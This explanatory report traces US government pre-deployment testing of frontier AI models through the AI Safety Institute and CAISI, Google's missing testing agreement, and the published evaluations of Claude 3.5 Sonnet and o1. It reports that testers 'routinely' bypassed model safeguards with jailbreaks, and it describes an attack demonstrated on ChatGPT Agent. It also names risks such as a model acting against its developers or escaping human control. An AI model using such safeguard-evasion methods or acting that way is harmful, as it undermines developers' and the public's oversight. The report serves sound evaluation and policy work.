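# Google and US Government Testing of Its AI Models: The AI Safety Institute and CAISI

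## The US testing body and what Google had promised by mid-2024

The US government announced its first agreements to test companies' AI models in August 2024, but Google was not among those companies. The government announced an agreement with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on 5 May 2026.

The testing body is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It works on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, a class that includes Google's leading Gemini models. Participation is voluntary for companies. NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 (*U.S. AI Safety Institute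 Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*) and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*).

By the summer of 2024 Google had signed on to three public statements on AI safety and joined the institute's research consortium. None of the wording amounts to consent to government testing, though some of it comes close. This is partly because of what the institute was and partly because of how the promises are phrased.

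### An institute without powers of its own

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Within days, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that it would set up the AI Safety Institute through NIST. The institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would also develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for outside researchers.

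The order's one compulsory tool was a reporting requirement. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are, roughly, powerful general models that could seriously help someone build weapons or break into computer systems, or that could evade human control. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would to find out what harm it can do. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.

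A company could meet that duty by submitting results from its own tests. Section 4.2 did not require it to give the government a model for testing, or to wait for a response before release. NIST's task under section 4.1 was to write guidelines to help developers run red-team tests, and to help make testing environments available.

The Center for AI Policy, in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, complained that Congress had never formally authorised the institute, which was created by an administrative change within an agency. The group was lobbying for a law, but its legal point is sound. Without that authorisation, the institute could not compel a company to submit a model or block a release, and a later administration could redirect it without legislation.

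The institute was also short of money. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024, which the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, called a "down payment" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The same budget round cut NIST's overall funding by nearly 12%, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, and a request from two House members for another $10 million failed. In July 2024 the institute received a one-time $10 million from a federal technology fund, announced in the General Services Administration's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). This brought its announced funding to at most $20 million. The Center for AI Policy, counting only the first $10 million, ranked the US below Britain, the EU,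 Canada and Singapore in announced funding for such institutes.

NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists seven members of the leadership team. Elizabeth Kelly was director, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, was head of AI safety. On 11 June 2024, Kelly presented a plan in *U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) to build "a new government capability to directly test frontier models", starting with capabilities that could threaten national security. The institute was still setting up direct testing at that point.

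### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model by someone outside the company before the public can use it. The developer gives the testers a near-final version, typically through a connection to its own servers so that the weights never leave the company. The developer may leave the model's safeguards in place, weaken them or remove them. These safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. NIST wrote in its May 2026 announcement that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

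The testers then measure what the model can do in a few dangerous fields. For hacking, they can give it a command line and a set of practice systems with known flaws, and count how many it breaks into. For biology and chemistry, they can ask it to plan a procedure or work out why an experiment failed, and have specialists grade the answers. These fields reflect the concerns behind the 2023 order, whose definition of a dual-use model includes models that make it easier for non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, or that find and exploit software flaws automatically.

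The testers run the same tasks on earlier models because a score means little by itself. Releasing a model that completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks changes little for an attacker if a model already on the market completes 38, but it matters much more if the older model completes only 10.

The last step is feedback to developers. Kelly's plan included sharing findings with them, and the institute said in August 2024 that it would suggest possible safety improvements to the two companies that had signed. The developer decides what to do with the advice. By 2026, evaluators from other parts of government could also take part, and gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes.

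The terms of access, starting with how finished the model is, heavily affect what such a test can show. Developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, and sometimes after it. A test of an early version can miss abilities that later training adds, and testers can learn little from it about safeguards the developer has not yet built. A test of the final version avoids both problems but may leave no time to act on a bad result.

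In a few days, testers can run automated question sets, but they will struggle to build tools that bring out the model's full ability, repeat long hacking tasks often enough for a stable average, or organise trials in which people attempt laboratory work with the model's help. A low score after a short test may therefore reflect a lack of testing time. Google DeepMind (2023) described a related difficulty in an October 2023 reply to questions from the British government, writing that developers sometimes discover a model's abilities only after it is widely available.

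Safeguards change what the testers are measuring. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 questions about dangerous pathogens and answers 25 of the other 30 correctly. The testers learn that it often refuses, but not how well it would have answered the other 70, which is what matters if a user gets around the refusals or a thief steals the weights. Testing a version without safeguards would show this, but not what an ordinary user could obtain from the released product, so a thorough evaluation needs both versions. The 2023 order's definition of a dual-use model rested on similar reasoning, since it included models released with safeguards against the dangerous uses.

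Even a test conducted on good terms has limits. UK AISI, Britain's government tester (now the AI Security Institute), describes an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" and considers the science too new for such an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Google DeepMind made a similar point in its 2023 reply, writing that nobody should treat evaluations as a failsafe.

### What Google had put its name to

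By mid-2024 Google had made general pledges and joined a research consortium, but it had not announced a testing agreement with the AI Safety Institute. A testing agreement sets out how the institute gets access to a particular developer's models. In a general pledge, a company states its intentions publicly rather than in an agreement with the institute, and chooses how to carry them out.

The earliest pledge dates from July 2023, when Google and six other companies accepted the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", covering biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks among others, and "drawing on independent domain experts". The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and Google's PaLM 2 was listed as one of those existing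 models. The companies also promised to publish reports on major new models, including their safety evaluations.

Google could keep the red-teaming promise by hiring a contractor. Government appears mainly in the second commitment, under which companies would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" and engage with the US government "as appropriate". On the day of the announcement, PBS carried an Associated Press report, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), which noted that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The commitments could not have named the institute, which did not yet exist. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

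Google DeepMind's reply to the British government that October described some of what the company was doing to act on the promise. It used outside evaluators, had taken part in a public red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacking convention, and was giving selected outsiders structured access to one of its leading models. It was also working on researcher access and evaluation methods with Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which soon became the British institute. The reply mentions NIST only in connection with Google's help on the AI Risk Management Framework, a guidance document, which suggests that Google's cooperation with government on model access had begun in London and not with NIST.

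The summit at Bletchley Park in England followed on 1 and 2 November 2023. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists Google and Google DeepMind among the companies that recognised the importance of collaborating with governments "on testing the next generation" of models. This is the closest any of the 2023 texts comes to consent to government testing. Under the statement, testing would take place both before and after deployment and would cover national security risks, among others.

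But the sentence on who would do the testing is about governments, which recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models developed in their countries, in accordance with local law. American law did not require such evaluations, so the clause gave the US institute nothing to enforce. The British government interpreted the outcome more generously, telling Parliament in a statement that companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Even under that interpretation, no company had named a tester, a model or a date, and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding.

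Google signed another set of commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is more specific than its predecessors about companies' own procedures. Each of the 16 signatories promised to publish a framework setting thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Google had just introduced the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

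The Seoul text is looser on government testing. Risk assessments "should" consider results from outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the possible evaluators include the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, which for Google was the United States. A company that had never given the US institute access to a model would still have kept the promise, because it would have had no such results to consider. Another clause asks signatories to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" make it hard to argue that Google had accepted government testing in Seoul.

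*Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024), a Google DeepMind post published just before that summit, fits this reading. It supports government work on evaluations in general but does not offer the US or British institute a model to test. The post reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group Google helped found, was discussing best practice in evaluation with both institutes. It also calls for common testing methods across countries and warns against conflicting national regimes.

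The last of these ties, the consortium, is the easiest to mistake for a testing agreement because its members sign a contract with NIST. The first membership list (NIST, 2024), published in February 2024, includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and also Bank of America, Visa and the New York Public Library. Any organisation could apply if it had "expertise, products, data, and/or models" to contribute, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and more than 600 sent letters of interest. Those selected had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard federal contract for joint research.

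The joint research studied how to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy. Members could contribute models, staff time or data, and membership did not entitle the institute to see a Gemini model before release. The group still exists, with a broader remit, as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and MeriTalk listed Google among its members in 2026.

The memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 were narrower and more concrete. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive one company's major new models before and after release. They were still voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding, so a company that withheld a model would have broken a promise without breaking the law.

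## August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign, Google does not

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced its first two testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. A Google spokesperson said then that the company was in discussions with the institute. Google had not signed an agreement when the Biden administration ended in January 2025, and neither side appears to have explained why. In those months the institute published detailed tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, but apparently nothing comparable on Gemini.

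### The terms of the memoranda

According to NIST, the memoranda provided for access to each company's "major new models" before and after release, and for joint research on how to measure a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute would work closely with UK AISI when suggesting safety improvements.

FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* noted that the agreements went "deeper" than the White House commitments because they let the government review models.

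The US and British governments had already agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024) quotes Kelly, the US institute's director, as saying that their memorandum allowed "joint testing exercises". FedScoop reported that UK AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and shared the results with the US institute. The US institute had therefore seen the results of at least one pre-deployment evaluation before it announced an agreement with any company. It could also use Inspect, a testing platform that UK AISI had built and made freely available, which Kelly mentioned in a 31 July interview published as CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024).

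NIST's announcement did not include the text of either memorandum, and its summary omits several important terms. It gives no minimum period of access and no definition of a "major" model. It does not mention any requirement that a company delay a release until testing is finished, or that the institute publish its findings. It also does not specify whether testers would get versions with the safeguards removed. The memoranda may have covered some of these points.

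In her July interview with CSIS, Kelly said the institute was interested in any model that showed a substantial increase in capabilities, not only those above the 10²⁶-operation reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. She gave Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o as examples of smaller models that had improved.

Press reports, including Jackson's, describe the memoranda as not legally binding, but NIST's announcement does not. The description is very likely correct because the institute lacked regulatory powers, which Kelly presented as an advantage. The terms were also open to change. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the parties had renegotiated both memoranda by May 2026.

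### Google's absence

Four weeks before the announcement, Kelly told CSIS that the institute had "commitments from all of the leading frontier model developers" to work with it on tests. When the interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked whether the companies had really requested independent government testing, she replied that such testing was part of the White House commitments and of commitments made through the G7.

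Kelly was presumably including Google, since it had accepted the White House commitments, although she did not name any companies in those answers. Those commitments did not promise the US government access to any model. Her remarks are good evidence that she expected Google to cooperate, but weak evidence that it had agreed to anything specific.

Some reporters noticed on the day of the announcement that Google had not signed. Neowin's *The U.S. AI Safety Institute will have early access to new models* called Google "notably absent", given that it was developing some of the most advanced models. The article treated Meta differently because anyone could download its Llama models, so the institute did not need permission to test them. But the institute would have needed Meta's cooperation to test an unreleased Llama model, just as it needed Google's to test Gemini.

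Google's only known statement on the subject from this period is second-hand. The Indonesian magazine InfoKomputer, citing the technology site Engadget, reported in *Tingkatkan Keamanan OpenAI dan Anthropic Kompak Berbagi Model AI* that a Google spokesperson said the company was in discussions with the institute and would share more information when it was available. The magazine did not specify the topic of the discussions, which was presumably an agreement like the two the institute had just announced.

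No contemporary report gives a reason for Google's absence, and neither Google nor the institute seems to have offered one. Unfinished talks could explain why Google had not signed by 29 August, but not why there was still no agreement in January 2025. Google does not appear to have disclosed what became of the talks. Kelly called the first two agreements "just the start", but did not mention Google in the interview TIME published a week later.

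The political setting also does little to explain why Google did not sign. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the most expensive models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of his company's agreement that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson read as a dig at the bill. Google and OpenAI had both written to California lawmakers with concerns about SB 1047, yet of the two only OpenAI signed a federal agreement.

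Two other large developers, Microsoft and xAI, also had no agreement until 2026. Google had let UK AISI test Gemini Ultra before release, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said the test found no significant risks that were not already known. If their account is right, Google did not object in principle to a government testing its models before release, though it is still unclear what, if anything, Google objected to in its dealings with the US government.

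### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published their evaluation of it four weeks later. This was the first time they had shared results from parallel pre-deployment tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

The testers had "a limited period of pre-deployment access", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. NIST did not say how many days this was. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release, which came 54 days after NIST announced the memoranda. If testing began only after the announcement, it took less than eight weeks.

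They ran separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The comparison models were the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions on a computer, as US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe in their technical report on the model. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with its reasoning and a proposed action. The software carried out that action in an isolated environment, added the result to the record and prompted the model for the next step. This continued until the model finished the task or used up its allowance of steps. Staff had first tried the set-up on practice tasks and fixed any prompts or tools that were holding the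 model back.

US AISI tested hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from security competitions. In each challenge, the model has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden string of text. It had ten attempts at each and needed only one to succeed. This scoring is sensible because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%), and the best reference model solved 14 (35%).

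UK AISI used 47 challenges and had written or commissioned 32 of them privately, so their solutions were less likely to be in the model's training data. Specialists graded the challenges by the skill they required. At the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, the upgraded model solved 90% of 29 tasks and the older Sonnet 82%. At "apprentice" level, meaning one to three years of professional experience, the upgraded model solved 36% of 14 tasks and the older one 29%, a difference of one task. No model solved any of three harder tasks rated for practitioners or above. On a few tasks, UK AISI also gave the model hints or corrected its steps to see how much human help it needed.

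The biology test used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. Without extra tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts on everything except reading tables in research papers. US AISI then gave the model a programming environment with software for analysing genetic sequences. This made it slightly better than the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, but made no clear difference on questions about cloning DNA. Testing the model only without tools would have understated what a user with ordinary scientific software could get from it.

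US AISI tested general research skills rather than knowledge of biological weapons, although the danger of such weapons motivated the questions. It noted that trials in which people attempt laboratory work with the model's help would be a better guide to real-world effects. UK AISI also ran biology tests but did not publish its findings.

To test software skills, US AISI asked the model to improve the quality or speed of machine-learning systems and scored it from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best improvement humans had achieved). The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, against 48% for the best reference model. In UK AISI's tests, it scored about the same on software engineering (66% against 64%) but noticeably better on general reasoning (47% against 35%).

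The safeguard results were the least reassuring. US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most worked. UK AISI added its own and found that testers could "routinely" get around the safeguards. NIST noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems, and that a developer may have protections beyond those in the version the institutes tested.

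US AISI and UK AISI warned against treating their results as a judgment of whether the model was safe to release. They had tested only a few areas, briefly, and at far lower cost than paying a person to do the same tasks. They expected real users to find better ways to use the model and defeat its safeguards. They had also tuned their agent software mainly for the two Sonnet models, so some of the small differences from OpenAI's models may be due to the software. The institutes planned longer tests after release, as their agreements with the companies allowed.

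### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their evaluation on 18 December. This time the tests covered only hacking, biology, and software and AI development. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as reference models. OpenAI again received the results before releasing the model.

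More US government agencies took part than NIST had described for the Sonnet test. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking evaluation, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The security experts read records of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the model's abilities might carry over to real attacks, neither of which an automated score can show.

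The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its answers, and the testers had to add simple mechanisms to help it recover. It also lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, according to the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The two institutes cautioned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

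The main scores of the two evaluations were as follows.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model, November | o1 | Best reference model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning systems (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
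| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Overall, o1 performed about as well as the reference models, including in biology, where it too did better with specialist software. The exception was the US hacking test, where it solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best reference models solved 14.

Judging by the standard errors alone, a different choice of 40 challenges might well have closed even that ten-point gap. US AISI and UK AISI put the standard error at 8.0 percentage points for o1's score and 7.6 for the best reference score. They calculated it by dividing the standard deviation across tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks, which for a 45% score on 40 tasks is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 0.080. The task-by-task results are stronger evidence of a gap, because o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography.

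In the British tests, by contrast, the upgraded Sonnet outscored o1 at apprentice level, 46% to 36%, although UK AISI judged that o1's performance at finding and exploiting flaws was within the margin of error of the best reference models. The technical report's summary gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, equal to the best reference model, but its detailed results and NIST's overview both give 36%. The lower figure is probably correct.

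The upgraded Sonnet's scores changed between the two evaluations, although the model did not. It was tested in November and used as a reference model in December. Its score on the US hacking challenges rose from 32.5% to 35%, a difference of one challenge. Its score at the British apprentice level rose from 36% to 46%, but the number of tasks at that level also fell from 14 to 13. On improving machine-learning systems, it scored 57% in November, while the best reference score in December was 49%. If the testers included it in that comparison, its score fell by at least eight points. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence of which model was more capable.

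UK AISI acknowledged that it had run out of time. It wrote that it could not assess "the ceiling of capabilities" for o1 on hacking, and that it had tried only one type of agent. Most of its tasks were at the two lowest skill levels, and none matched the abilities of a state-backed attacker. That is a large omission for a government worried about national security, but the institute noted that automated tests at that level are inherently difficult to prepare.

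It is less clear what the companies did with the results. The institutes did not report any changes that Anthropic or OpenAI made in response. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in the safety report it published with o1 but did not include the results, which were not public until the institutes released them almost two weeks later.

### No published US test of Gemini

No comparable US report on a Gemini model appears to exist from August 2024 to January 2025. The reference models in the two published evaluations all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the testers used versions that were already available to paying customers. They could presumably have bought access to a released Gemini model without any agreement with Google. The institutes did not explain their choice of models.

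The US institute may have tested Gemini even though it published no report. The known terms of the memoranda did not oblige it to publish, and UK AISI kept its biology results for both models private. The US institute could have tested a released Gemini model without telling anyone. Testing one before release would have required Google's cooperation, and there is no public sign of such cooperation in these months.

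Later evidence also suggests that Google had no formal agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes Google DeepMind's May 2026 agreement as new, whereas the government called the OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda "renegotiated". In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the institute, named only OpenAI and Anthropic when she described its pre-deployment access agreements. This is weaker evidence because the host had asked about those two companies. Her suggestion in the podcast that Gemini might be more susceptible to questions about chemical or biological weapons is not evidence that the institute had tested the model, because she said she was making the example up.

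## 2025 to April 2026: the institute becomes CAISI while Google has no announced agreement

Google still had no testing agreement when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration repealed the 2023 executive order on AI, renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and gave it new tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with it. When Google described outside testing of Gemini in 2025, it named the British government's tester and a few private firms, but apparently not the US institute. The only clear published Gemini result co-written by CAISI staff came from a public contest and tested a model Google had already released.

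### A new name for the institute

Trump rescinded the 2023 order soon after taking office, which ended its reporting requirement. This did not abolish the institute, as *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, the government had neither the reporting requirement nor an announced agreement with Google through which to learn about the model.

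The institute looked close to collapse in early 2025. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February, and a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2025) noted that her departure made the institute's direction under Trump uncertain. Two weeks later, after press reports of coming layoffs at NIST, Meyer judged that the institute was "effectively done for".

On 2 April, Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs AI security contests, announced that the US institute would help judge a UK AISI contest in which participants tried to make AI agents misbehave. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the contest. Google and the US institute were therefore at least involved in the same project that spring, though judging contest entries is very different from testing a company's unreleased models.

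Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on 3 June, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained of "censorship and regulations" "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The charge was odd because the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that CAISI does not have that power either.

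Lutnick could do this without Congress, which had still not authorised the institute. The House Science Committee had approved a bill in 2024 to authorise a similar centre. In January 2026 the committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), still described what that bill "would" do, which suggests it had not become law.

### What changed in the mandate

The table compares the institute's stated tasks and early work with the list that Lutnick gave CAISI.

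| Subject | US AISI, late 2023 to May 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Lead the government's work on AI safety, especially by evaluating the most advanced models | The word "safety" does not appear in the list of tasks |
| National security | First priority for direct testing; security agencies helped to test OpenAI's o1 | Lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons |
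| Foreign models | Not a founding task; both published pre-deployment evaluations covered American models | Assess rival countries' models, their adoption, and possible backdoors or foreign influence |
| Standards | Develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content | Write security guidelines, help industry with voluntary standards and promote US "dominance" of international ones |
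| Voluntary agreements | Signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 | Make agreements with developers and with private evaluators |
| Work with other countries | Joint testing with UK AISI | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad |

The new language is a clear break from 2024. In a NIST notice that February, Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, described the agency's job as creating "the science, practice, and policy of AI safety and trustworthiness". Lutnick's 2025 list contains nothing so broad. It directs CAISI towards "demonstrable risks", a phrase that seems intended to exclude more speculative dangers, such as a future system escaping human control. The 2024 evaluations also measured how well models could do AI research, a skill that matters mainly to people worried about AI speeding up its own development. Lutnick did not mention it, although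 his examples of risks were not exhaustive.

The practical arrangements changed much less. The office stayed inside NIST, where the Commerce Department had placed it in 2024 (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Companies still took part voluntarily, and hacking, biology and chemistry remained the main subjects. The plan still included help from other agencies, and the Commerce Department said CAISI would work with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests.

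Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. Carvao is more convincing about the government's priorities, but the advocacy group is more convincing about the work itself, since a company in Google's position faced much the same request as before, to let government staff test its models for a few specific dangers. Whatever had kept Google from signing in 2024, the new mandate did not make the terms obviously harder to accept, and CAISI's promise to defend American companies against foreign regulation might even have made it a more attractive partner.

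### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July, gave CAISI a much longer list of tasks. According to the House Science Committee's summary, CAISI would lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and new kinds of security vulnerability. It would build testing programmes for these risks with national security agencies and research institutions, and the government would prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers to CAISI and several other agencies.

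The plan also gave CAISI a share in several joint projects:

- gathering intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects, with the Energy Department, the White House and the intelligence agencies
- writing technical standards for high-security data centres
- improving the government's ability to respond to AI incidents
- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure, with the Department of Homeland Security
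- supporting research on how AI systems work, how to keep them under human control and how to make them resist attack

That last item restores some of what the June list left out, because keeping AI under human control is a traditional safety concern. But the plan treats control as a research topic and does not require companies to submit models for testing on it.

CAISI also had the political task of studying Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publishing evaluations of their censorship and their agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. This explains why most of the model evaluations CAISI later published were of Chinese systems.

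These were all recommendations to federal agencies, and none required Google to give CAISI a model. The House committee's paper describes CAISI as a body that "tests and evaluates the most advanced American and foreign AI models", but this general description doesn't show whether CAISI had tested Gemini.

### OpenAI and Anthropic keep working with CAISI

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the American and British testers. These accounts show that testing of American models continued through the change of administration, even though CAISI was publishing little about it.

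Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its work with the two government teams began with consultations and grew into an ongoing partnership. Both teams got access to its systems "at various stages of model development", so they could test repeatedly instead of once before each release.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports more than a year of CAISI evaluations in hacking, chemistry, biology, and other fields related to national security. It also describes a newer kind of work, in which CAISI tested the security of a product as well as the abilities of the model inside it.

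The product was ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. It can operate a computer for the user, including on websites where the user has logged in. OpenAI gave a CAISI team early access, which the team used to learn how the system was built. The team then looked for weaknesses in the released version, so only part of the work took place before deployment.

CAISI found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The team thought at first that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but later demonstrated an attack that succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

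The case shows why the length of access matters, since the team would have recorded two harmless bugs if it had stopped after its initial analysis. It also shows a developer making a specific repair because of a US government test, which the 2024 reports on Claude and o1 did not. OpenAI, the source of this account, had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but a company has little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product.

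OpenAI gives more detail about the access UK AISI had. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse. It received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. They met roughly every week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI had the same level of access.

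### Google's account of Gemini's outside testers

Google published nothing comparable about CAISI in this period. Its disclosures about outside testing are scattered across several documents, some of which identify the testers more fully than others.

In April 2025 Google filed a report with the OECD under a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. Asked whether it used outside expertise to assess risks, Google (2025) said that "domain experts and a government body" had tested Gemini 1.5 using their own methods. Some of these groups worked full-time and others one or two days a week.

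Google did not name the government body, but it was very probably UK AISI. Gemini 1.5 first appeared in February 2024, when the US institute had only just announced its leadership. The US institute was still setting up direct testing that June. Elsewhere in the filing, Google lists UK AISI among the organisations it works with on safety practices and standards. It mentions NIST as the source of a risk management framework it follows, but does not name the US institute in its answers about testing. The form did not ask companies to identify their testers, so this omission is weak evidence by itself.

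Gemini 2.5 Pro is a more useful case, because there is a comparison with other companies' models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared eight developers' use of outside evaluators, drawing on company documents and a survey. Its entries on government testers were as follows:

- **OpenAI (GPT-5):** CAISI and UK AISI, both for hacking, biology and chemistry, and for safeguards
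- **Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5):** UK AISI, for signs that the model might act against its developers' intentions
- **Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro):** no named tester of any kind
- **xAI (Grok 4):** outside testing, but no named tester
- **Z.ai (GLM-4.6):** a Chinese government-affiliated academy, for "general safety issues"
- **Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba:** no outside testing mentioned

The Future of Life Institute recorded that Google's testers "include civil society and commercial organizations". That wording doesn't rule out a government tester, but it would be a strange way to describe a group that included a US agency. Google told TIME that even UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its March release.

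The comparison also shows that Google gave at least one of the testers it did use three to five weeks of continuous access before a release, compared with two to three weeks at OpenAI. But Google's testers worked with a version that had its safety filters switched off, while OpenAI gave some testers a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training to refuse dangerous requests. Gemini could therefore still refuse a tester's requests. Google paid its testers and let them choose their methods, but its own staff rated the severity of the testers' findings and wrote the reports.

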